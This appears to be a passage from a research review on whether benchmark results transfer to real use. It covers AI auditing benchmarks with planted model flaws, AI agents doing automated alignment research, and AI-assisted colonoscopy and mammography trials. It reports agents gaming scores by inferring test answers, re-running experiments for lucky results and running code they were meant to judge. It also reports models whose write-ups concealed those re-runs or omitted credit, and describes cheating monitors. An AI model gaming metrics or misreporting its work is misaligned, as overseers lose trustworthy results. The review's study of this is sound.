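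AuditBench varies how it plants behaviours, so a tool that works on all four kinds of model is less likely to be exploiting a peculiarity of one method. This is a good reason to prefer it to an auditing game with a single model. However, *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) suggests that four kinds may be too few. The team used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, including an obsession with submarines, in small models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily tools found the quirk still varied greatly with the planting method, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk.

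The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into a model's original training data, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. So did a cheaper method, in which a fresh model learned the quirk from another model's answers. Activation oracles, which are AI models trained to interpret another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 16% of the time in these "student" models, compared with 41% in models trained directly. Since the quirks were harmless and the models were far smaller than commercial ones, these percentages may not hold for harmful flaws in commercial models. But the results support the suspicion that the usual planting methods make auditing tools look better than they are.

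Planting can also make a flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the training had often damaged the general abilities of models in two published collections. Some models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor could not get an explanation from them. In both collections, one common interpretability tool worked better on models that had kept more of their original ability. In a third set, which Wang and colleagues trained to have medical biases, this relationship depended on the bias. Because unrealistic training adds error in both directions, lowering every score would not correct for it.

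A model may not have the flaw it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the model used for the main results. To pass, a model had to show its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be right, but the benchmark would count this as a miss. In the main set, Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 models showed their behaviour more than the unaltered model did, though some much more strongly than others.

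The second reply is that auditing agents have also found flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic used two of its 2025 agents on real models, and one of them found several behaviours that the company described when it released Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. But nobody knows how many other behaviours Claude 4 had, so there is no way to calculate the share the agents found. There is also no way to tell whether people would have noticed the same behaviours without the agents.

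*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to real user prompts, and established its causes by editing the prompts and sampling new answers. For example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The researchers gave the agent three tools that read a model's internal activity, all of which had helped in games with planted flaws. None improved the agent's predictions, even after an AI system spent a night optimising how the agent used them.

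Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier for an auditor to find because they often show up inside the model as an out-of-place topic, such as submarines in a conversation about tax. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt itself. The tools detected both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

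This is the best evidence so far that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones, but Karvonen and colleagues changed the task as well as the flaws. Their agent already knew what the odd behaviour was and had to predict its cause, while AuditBench's agent had to discover the behaviour. They also excluded tools that alter the model or its prompt, because these would have given away the answer, whereas AuditBench's most successful tools change the prompt. To find out how much of the lost uplift comes from the flaws themselves, researchers would have to give the same agent the same task on both planted and natural behaviours.

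## Automated alignment research, scored on a metric or judged by experts

Auditing agents search for flaws. Anthropic has also tested agents that try to fix them by choosing a method, running experiments and building on the results with little human help. Anthropic's researchers judged this work mostly by automatic scores, and the agents did very well. Agents did much worse when other groups had human experts examine their research.

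### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's first study of this kind was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training examples for a stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, and the challenge is to make the strong model better than the weak one anyway. Researchers use this setup to imitate a future in which people may have to train AI systems more capable than themselves.

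The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (A_method − A_weak) / (A_ceiling − A_weak)

A_weak is the teacher's accuracy, A_method is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and A_ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. In an invented example where the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and a method reaches 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A method that leaves the strong model less accurate than its teacher has a negative PGR.

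*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on this problem. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Each agent got a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, and could read the others' findings. It sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

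This gap is very large, but the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, and the agents spent far more hours. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic's team paid human researchers in a later study. So the agents may have cost about as much as the people, and they scored much higher.

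The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data worked as a validation set (data for choosing between methods). The 0.97 is the agents' score on data they had tuned against, so results on other data are more informative.

### What carried over, and what the agents exploited

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' ideas to two new tasks, checking answers to maths problems and checking code, retuning the settings but keeping the methods the same. The best idea recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, and Anthropic notes that the code result was still double the human baseline. The other idea reached 0.75 on maths but made the model worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the model could do much less on code.

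The researchers also tried an idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but the full post identifies it as a different idea, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how the 0.97 method would do on a production model. The idea they tried used the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, but those preferences were too weak on the production data to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect another technique could have drawn out stronger preferences.

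Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to assess, repeated an experiment with different random settings and kept the best result, or worked out the correct test answers from small changes in their score. Anthropic disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they blocked them, the agents found new ones.

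Limiting the number of submissions did not help much. The agents used their submissions more carefully, and the same shortcuts reappeared unless the limit was as low as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts even worked on test problems that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training problems, because both sets contained the same patterns.

### Ten alignment failures and stricter tests

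*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a second Anthropic study, addressed many of these problems. In it, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

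Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark b, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

The baseline is the model's score before the agents trained it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if the model fails to improve on even one. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 53%.

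A side experiment shows why it matters to use several benchmarks. Agents optimised for a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. Their method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

| Problem in April | Safeguard in August | What could still go wrong |
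|---|---|---|
| Agents worked out test answers from their scores | Agents submit a trained model, and a separate evaluator tests it on questions they never see | Agents can still tune their methods to the overall scores |
| Methods exploited patterns in one dataset | Methods must improve several benchmarks, and researchers then use a held-out one | All the benchmarks may share a flaw |
| Agents took forbidden shortcuts | An AI monitor reads the code before training, and another looks for cheating afterwards | The monitors may miss well-hidden cheating |
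| Agents could explain a result after the fact | Agents must describe each method before they see its score | A description can be accurate even if the method is poor |
| An idea did not help a production model | Researchers try the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger | Commercial models may still respond differently |

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On the held-out benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. This is much stronger evidence than the April result, because the agents had never received a score on those benchmarks. The methods also worked on the larger models.

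The monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier score. Only one attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that are.

### Why the best of 150 looks too good

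Even if no agent cheats, picking the highest of many scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose 150 methods each have a true score of 0.50, and each is measured independently with a standard error of 0.03. The highest measurement will be about 2.65 standard errors too high on average, which is about 0.08, so the winner will appear to score about 0.58.

| Equally good methods tried | Average overestimate for the best one |
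|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 150 | 0.08 |
| 1,500 | 0.10 |

A standard error of 0.03 is realistic for accuracy on a 200-question test, the average size in the August study. The standard error of a "share of the gap" would be somewhat different, because that score divides by the gap and then combines results from several tests.

The overestimate is smaller if some methods are better than others, because the top score then depends more on quality and less on luck. For example, if the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average overestimate falls to about 0.02. It also shrinks if the methods share some of their measurement error, as they probably do when they are all tested on the same questions. Luck therefore probably explains only a small part of the August gains. Luck matters more in close comparisons, such as which of two good methods is better. Chen and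 colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 scored methods biases their result upwards.

A fresh, independent test removes this bias because the winner's error on it is as likely to be negative as positive, even though its error on the original test was probably favourable. In the example, the winner would score 0.50 on average on the fresh test.

Once researchers use a test to choose between methods, it no longer gives an unbiased score for the method they choose. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmarks to pick one of the leading methods for further tests. If they had three equally good methods to choose from, the winner's held-out score would be about 0.025 too high, again assuming a standard error of 0.03. The held-out results they reported avoid this bias because they are for whichever method scored highest on the original benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also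 tested the method they had picked in a set of audits that played no part in the choice, using Petri, the automated auditor that also featured in AuditBench.

A new test does not remove errors that it shares with the original test. For example, if every benchmark for deception gives higher scores to models that sound cautious, a method that only makes a model sound cautious will do well on all of them.

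### Petri as a measure of success

In Chen and colleagues' Petri audits, one AI model acts as the auditor and invents a new scenario to provoke a particular failure. It talks to the model being tested for one, three or five turns. A judge, the same kind of AI model as the auditor, then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. Petri's scenarios and format differ from those of the benchmarks, so the trained models had learned more than how to answer benchmark questions.

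Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and the researchers' agents ran on another Claude model, so they may all miss the same problems. People could check for this by rating a sample of the conversations.

The Petri results also cast doubt on how much the last part of the agents' search achieved. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model's Petri score was 7.5. A method near the middle of the leaderboard reduced it to 5.4 and the winning method reduced it to 5.7, a difference well within the error. A method near the bottom worsened it to 8.1, even though the model's benchmark score had improved slightly. On prompt injection, the winning method improved on the untrained model by 6.6 points, and a method near the middle of the leaderboard improved on it by 6.2.

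We would expect this if the higher benchmark scores came partly from luck or from details of the benchmarks, or if further improvements were real but too small for Petri to detect. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell.

### Safer, or only less helpful

A model can get a good safety score by refusing to answer. Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten failures at once in a much larger open model, GLM-4-32B. Over seven days, the best method that passed every check scored 21.61 out of 100. The researchers rejected another method that scored 48.02 because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without the refusal check, the best score would have more than doubled, but the model would have been less useful.

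The main study also checked for lost abilities by comparing models on general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, but the check usually missed drops of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The reported methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged.

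They also concede that their methods may harm abilities they did not test, and that the safety gains may not last through extensive further training on other tasks. An even harder problem is that some alignment failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve.

### Agents against human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

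But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each one. The people also had fewer chances to be lucky, with an average of about four ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

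The choice of average also changes how large the agents' lead appears. For deception, Anthropic's August summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%. The 85% averages the best results from several runs, while the 20% averages the proposals of six people, including the poor ones. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The researchers then tested whether human ideas would help the agents. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the agents did not need an expert to choose their starting point for these problems. However, the agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature and relied on people to define the failures and build the tests.

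None of these comparisons measures uplift to people who work with the agents.

### A trial on an early version of Opus 4.8

The small models in the main study were much weaker than the agents that trained them. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix alignment failures in an early checkpoint (a saved, partly trained version) of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The checkpoint had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the measured gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

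This is impressive for so little data, but the evidence is weaker than in the main study because the agents optimised the Petri score itself. Petri was therefore no longer a held-out test, and the best-scoring of more than 50 attempts would tend to look better than it was. The comparison may also favour the agents if Anthropic's usual training is meant to serve goals that Petri does not measure.

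The same applies to Anthropic's statement that the agents' solution was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That may be a fair comparison of how much data each used to reach a similar Petri score, but it reflects how efficiently each made the model safe only if the two models were also similarly safe in ways that Petri did not measure. Anthropic could check this by testing both models on failures that the agents had not tried to fix, and again after further training.

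### When the original researchers judge the work

Much research has no score to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished conference papers. The papers' own authors then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

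One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, like those in Anthropic's August study. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem without help. Their initial ideas resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon and settled for weak negative results. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a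 huge leap".

An AI reviewer repeatedly read the agents' drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have changed the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. In these two cases, finding the faults was less difficult than knowing which ones mattered and what to do about them.

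Two bad papers are not enough to show that AI reviewers can already judge research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right both times. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, since it mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

Expert judgement has its own problems. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but the study covers only two questions. It shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but they didn't give human researchers the same six days, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

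Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the model alone can't explain why the agents did so well in one and so badly in the other. The difference in tasks is the more likely explanation. Anthropic's agents received a score after each attempt and could keep whatever raised it. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what would count as progress, so their tasks were closer to the fuzzy ones that worry Bowkis and colleagues. But the studies also gave their agents different tools and instructions, and only an experiment that kept these the same could show how much the score itself contributed.

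### A score that experts had to correct

Epoch AI, a research organisation, used both a numerical target and a close reading of agents' work to test whether they could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the original technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips.

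GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the original technique's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have contributed to this result.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had re-run nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the re-runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the models' new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely mentioned the earlier work the models had drawn on. A manager who read only the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded.

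Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour and found no significant cases. Their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases of subagents misreporting results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in both tests, honestly reported a negative result for Kirgis and colleagues but concealed its re-runs in Epoch AI's test. This may have been because Epoch AI gave it a numerical target, and re-running an experiment is an easy way to raise a number. Re-runs were also the most common form of cheating in Anthropic's August study. But Sol worked under different conditions in the two tests, so the target may not explain the difference.

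Newer models did better on Epoch AI's test but did not fully solve it, even though they had probably seen the original paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published technique, without mentioning where the idea came from. Kinniment and colleagues say research-related abilities are improving rapidly, so these scores may soon be out of date. Higher scores would not make the write-ups more reliable, so someone would still have to read the code and transcripts.

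The time people spend checking the agents' work could decide whether automated research helps. Owen and Bye argue that having to check everything carefully makes that work less valuable. But in April, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing their own. Neither group reports how many hours people spent checking, which a laboratory would need to know to calculate how much research time the agents had saved.

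## Medical screening, from trial to routine practice

Automated alignment research is too new for anyone to have followed it from a first trial into years of ordinary use. Doctors have done this with AI that helps them look for cancer.

### AI help in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. The doctor looks for polyps, which are small growths, and especially for adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video as it arrives and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it.

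Researchers usually judge the software by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma that a laboratory confirms. This rate is a proxy, because the procedure is meant to prevent cancer. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that each one-point rise in the rate goes with a 3% fall in cancers that appear between examinations. The rate is also crude, since a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one.

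In 2020, Repici and colleagues published an early trial of the AI system GI Genius, with 685 patients at three Italian centres. With the system, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm.

Many trials followed. Shinozaki and colleagues combined 48 of them, covering 38,986 patients and 16 AI systems, in a network meta-analysis. This method compares several treatments through a shared alternative, in this case colonoscopy without AI. The adenoma detection rate was higher with AI in 42 of the 48 trials. The three systems with the strongest evidence raised it by a relative 15% to 26%. If doctors would otherwise find adenomas in 25% of patients, a 15% increase means finding them in about 37 more patients per 1,000.

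The result is weaker in some subsets of the trials. When Shinozaki and colleagues kept only multicentre trials, GI Genius was the only system with a statistically clear gain. When they excluded trials whose authors had ties to manufacturers, two systems still had clear gains. They rate the evidence for the best-studied systems as moderate or better, but another team that reviewed more than 40 such trials called the certainty "very low" because of bias, inconsistency and unpublished results.

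### Trials in everyday settings

Two later trials in everyday settings found almost no difference in detection rates with and without AI. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (Maas, Rath and colleagues, 2024) covered 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada and reported a rate of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) covered 914 patients at five German practices and reported 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it.

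However, some tests in routine practice found a benefit. MDedge reports that COLO-DETECT, a British trial of GI Genius in routine colonoscopy, found more adenomas with AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs randomised which of its facilities received the same system. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, doctors at the 42 facilities that received it detected more adenomas than doctors at 97 that did not.

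The table compares the four trials that randomised patients. The first two confidence intervals are calculated from the published counts.

| Trial | Centres | Patients | With AI (%) | Without AI (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues | 3 | 685 | 54.8 | 40.4 | 14.4 (7.0 to 21.8) |
| COLO-DETECT | 12 | 1,966 | 56.6 | 48.4 | 8.3 (3.9 to 12.7) |
| Maas and colleagues | 7 | 497 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 0.7 (−7.8 to 9.3) |
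| Lux and colleagues | 5 | 914 | 34.5 | 32.9 | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |

The two null trials contradict the positive ones less than they seem to. The pooled estimate for GI Genius is a 15% relative improvement, which would have added about five or six percentage points in either trial. Both trials' confidence intervals include gains of that size and exclude only a gain as large as the one Repici and colleagues found.

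Both trials were too small because their planners expected a bigger effect. Maas and colleagues had assumed that AI would raise the rate from 18% to 27%, but their doctors already found adenomas in nearly 38% of patients without it. Lux and colleagues calculate that they would have needed more than 6,000 patients per group to confirm a difference as small as the one they saw.

### The Stanford trial and its doctors

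Researchers at Stanford University made GI Genius available to 24 doctors for three months of ordinary outpatient work. This was a pragmatic trial, which tests a tool under everyday rather than ideal conditions. Unlike COLO-DETECT, which was also pragmatic, it was not randomised. Ladabaum and colleagues reported the result in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (2023).

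Doctors in Stanford's endoscopy unit used the AI software in 97% of colonoscopies, but the unit did not keep it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports detection rates of 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it. The odds ratio of 1.14 slightly favors AI, presumably because it adjusts for differences between the patients. Its confidence interval, 0.83 to 1.56, includes both a loss and a considerable gain.

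*Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial* (Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues, 2024) then surveyed the doctors. Before they learned the result, 43% of respondents thought AI had improved their overall performance and 38% thought it had raised their detection rates, but only 10% thought it had found a meaningful number of polyps they had missed. Most were surprised by the result. The programmers in METR's study were similarly mistaken about how much AI helped them.

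The doctors had liked the software, and 72% wanted it for all their colonoscopies, so Watkins and colleagues rule out distrust as the explanation. They suggest that doctors may have dismissed some correct boxes as false alarms, or looked at a real adenoma and judged it harmless. They also suspect that the software could not help with polyps in parts of the bowel that doctors did not bring into view.

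### Why the results differ

This last explanation is easier to assess if we break the task into steps:

share of adenomas removed = share brought into view × share of those noticed × share of those correctly judged and removed

The software directly improves only the share of visible adenomas that the doctor notices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor brings 80% of adenomas into view, notices 90% of those and correctly removes 95% of the ones noticed. The doctor then removes about 68% of all adenomas. If AI raises the share noticed to 98%, the total rises to about 74%. But if the doctor relies on the software and inspects the folds of the bowel less carefully, so that only 73% of adenomas come into view, the total falls back to about 68%.

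In *Augment, but not replace*, Fischer comments on a trial in which AI raised detection but doctors still missed adenomas, mainly because they had not brought them into view. Watkins and colleagues suggest that part of the gain in the successful trials may have come from doctors working more carefully and exposing more of the bowel when they used AI. The Stanford survey gives mixed evidence on this. Nearly half of the doctors said the software made them concentrate on exposing the bowel better. After seeing the result, 29% thought it might have made doctors relax, a view more common among those with the highest detection rates. Neither survey measured how much bowel the doctors exposed.

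Doctors can't be blinded to a box that AI draws on their screen, and in many early trials the doctors had also helped write the study. They may have wanted AI to succeed and tried harder when it was on. But the doctors in the trials by Maas and colleagues and by Lux and colleagues weren't blinded either, so lack of blinding cannot by itself explain why only some trials found a gain. For it to explain the difference, its effect would have to depend on how much the doctors cared about the result.

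People may also work differently because they know someone is studying them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Lux and colleagues cite a study in which doctors took longer and found more adenomas when they knew someone was timing them. If the effect is equal with and without AI, it raises both detection rates and may leave less for AI to improve. It exaggerates the benefit only if doctors feel more closely watched when the AI is on. Maas and colleagues think the effect may have worn off during their trial, which lasted almost two years.

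Skill probably matters, although the evidence is mixed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors but not six experienced ones. The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among the inexperienced doctors and went from 28.3% to 26.7% among the experienced ones. In the German trial, doctors with low detection rates also seemed to gain most, but that difference could be due to chance.

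However, Repici and colleagues found their large gain among experts, and the Stanford researchers saw no sign that AI helped weaker doctors more. A detection rate also depends on the patients. A doctor who examines people with a positive stool test will find more adenomas than an equally skilled doctor who examines people at average risk.

No single cause explains the results of all the trials. The most cautious reading is that the software usually produces a modest gain, that some early trials overestimated it, and that small trials in everyday settings could not detect it reliably. How doctors use the software may determine how much of the gain remains.

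### Whether finding more adenomas prevents more cancer

Medical researchers call a proxy like the adenoma detection rate a surrogate outcome, and Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. The link between detection rates and cancer comes from observational studies, and doctors with high rates may also clean the bowel better, look behind more folds and remove polyps more completely. Software that points out small adenomas can raise a doctor's rate without changing any of these habits, so the 3% rule may not apply to that increase.

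The German trial shows how the surrogate can hide a change in what doctors find. Lux and colleagues counted 261 adenomas with AI and 264 without it. With AI, 193 were smaller than 6 mm and 66 were known to be 6 mm or larger. Without it, the counts were 162 and 98. The patients in the AI group may have had fewer large adenomas. But if AI drew the doctors' attention towards small ones, the similar totals would hide a loss, since larger adenomas are generally more dangerous.

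Other evidence on dangerous growths is mixed. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* (2023) covers a Spanish trial in which AI did not improve detection of advanced neoplasia (cancers and high-risk adenomas). Zhou describes a later meta-analysis in which detection rose slightly across 22 studies, from 11.5% of patients to 12.7%. In the trial by Maas and colleagues, doctors with AI found more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can also become cancer, but this was a secondary outcome and only just statistically significant.

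Professional bodies have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Lux and colleagues report that a guideline in the *British Medical Journal* advises against using the software for screening, while the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommends it. The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation because it is very uncertain about the effect on cancer cases and deaths. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* says that ACCEPT, a large study now under way, could provide an answer.

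### What MASAI measured

MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, came closer to measuring harm. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group.

Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms, so detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. This overdiagnosis exposes women to treatment they did not need. Interval cancers are a better outcome to measure, because screening failed to catch them in time and they tend to be more aggressive. In MASAI, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

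The AI group therefore had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, so earlier detection may have helped. Others may have been harmless. Two years of follow-up cannot distinguish between these cases, and Sánchez points out that the trial's published analyses did not assess overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

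Overdiagnosis also affects sensitivity, which in this trial is the number of screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the additional screen-detected cancers rather than from a fall in interval cancers.

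Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. This is reassuring, because a reader can find more cancers by calling back many more healthy women. The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these figures only descriptively.

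### What non-inferiority proves

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a set margin, here 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers was 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20.

In a group of 100,000 women, standard screening would lead to about 176 interval cancers. The trial's confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer to about 32 more with AI, so the result does not prove that AI-supported screening misses no more cancers than standard screening. The same data would have failed the test if the margin had been 15%. Whether the trial's 20% margin is acceptable depends on how much risk people will accept in return for less reading work.

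The result also depends on what the software is compared with. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, so the software could save work by sending most examinations to only one. A country that already uses one radiologist per mammogram could not save work this way, and its missed-cancer rate before adopting the software would be different.

For many uses of AI in safety work, non-inferiority is still the right thing to test. A laboratory that wants AI to make audits quicker needs to know that the audits have not become much worse, and it has to decide in advance how much worse would be too much.

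### Software that spread before anyone knew it helped

An older kind of computer-aided mammography became standard in most American screening before large studies had established that it helped patients. US regulators approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare soon paid extra for its use. The software marked suspicious areas, and in tests it could mark cancers that radiologists had overlooked.

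*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) studied 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which meant more false alarms for healthy women. Biopsies rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms barely changed.

Radiologists might have needed time to learn to use the software, and early versions were designed for film. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) is a fairer test because it covers more than 600,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with the software and without it. Those who read some mammograms with the software and others without it had lower sensitivity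 when they used it, perhaps because they looked less carefully at areas it had not marked.

Neither study randomised women, so differences between the women or the facilities may have affected the figures. But a large benefit would probably have been visible in so much data. Today's software is much better, so this failure does not mean that MASAI's results will disappear in routine use. It does show that marking overlooked cancers in a test does not guarantee a benefit in routine use. Similarly, auditing tools that produced good evidence in isolation often failed to help the agents in AuditBench. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening, this time with evidence on missed cancers available.

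### When the baseline moves

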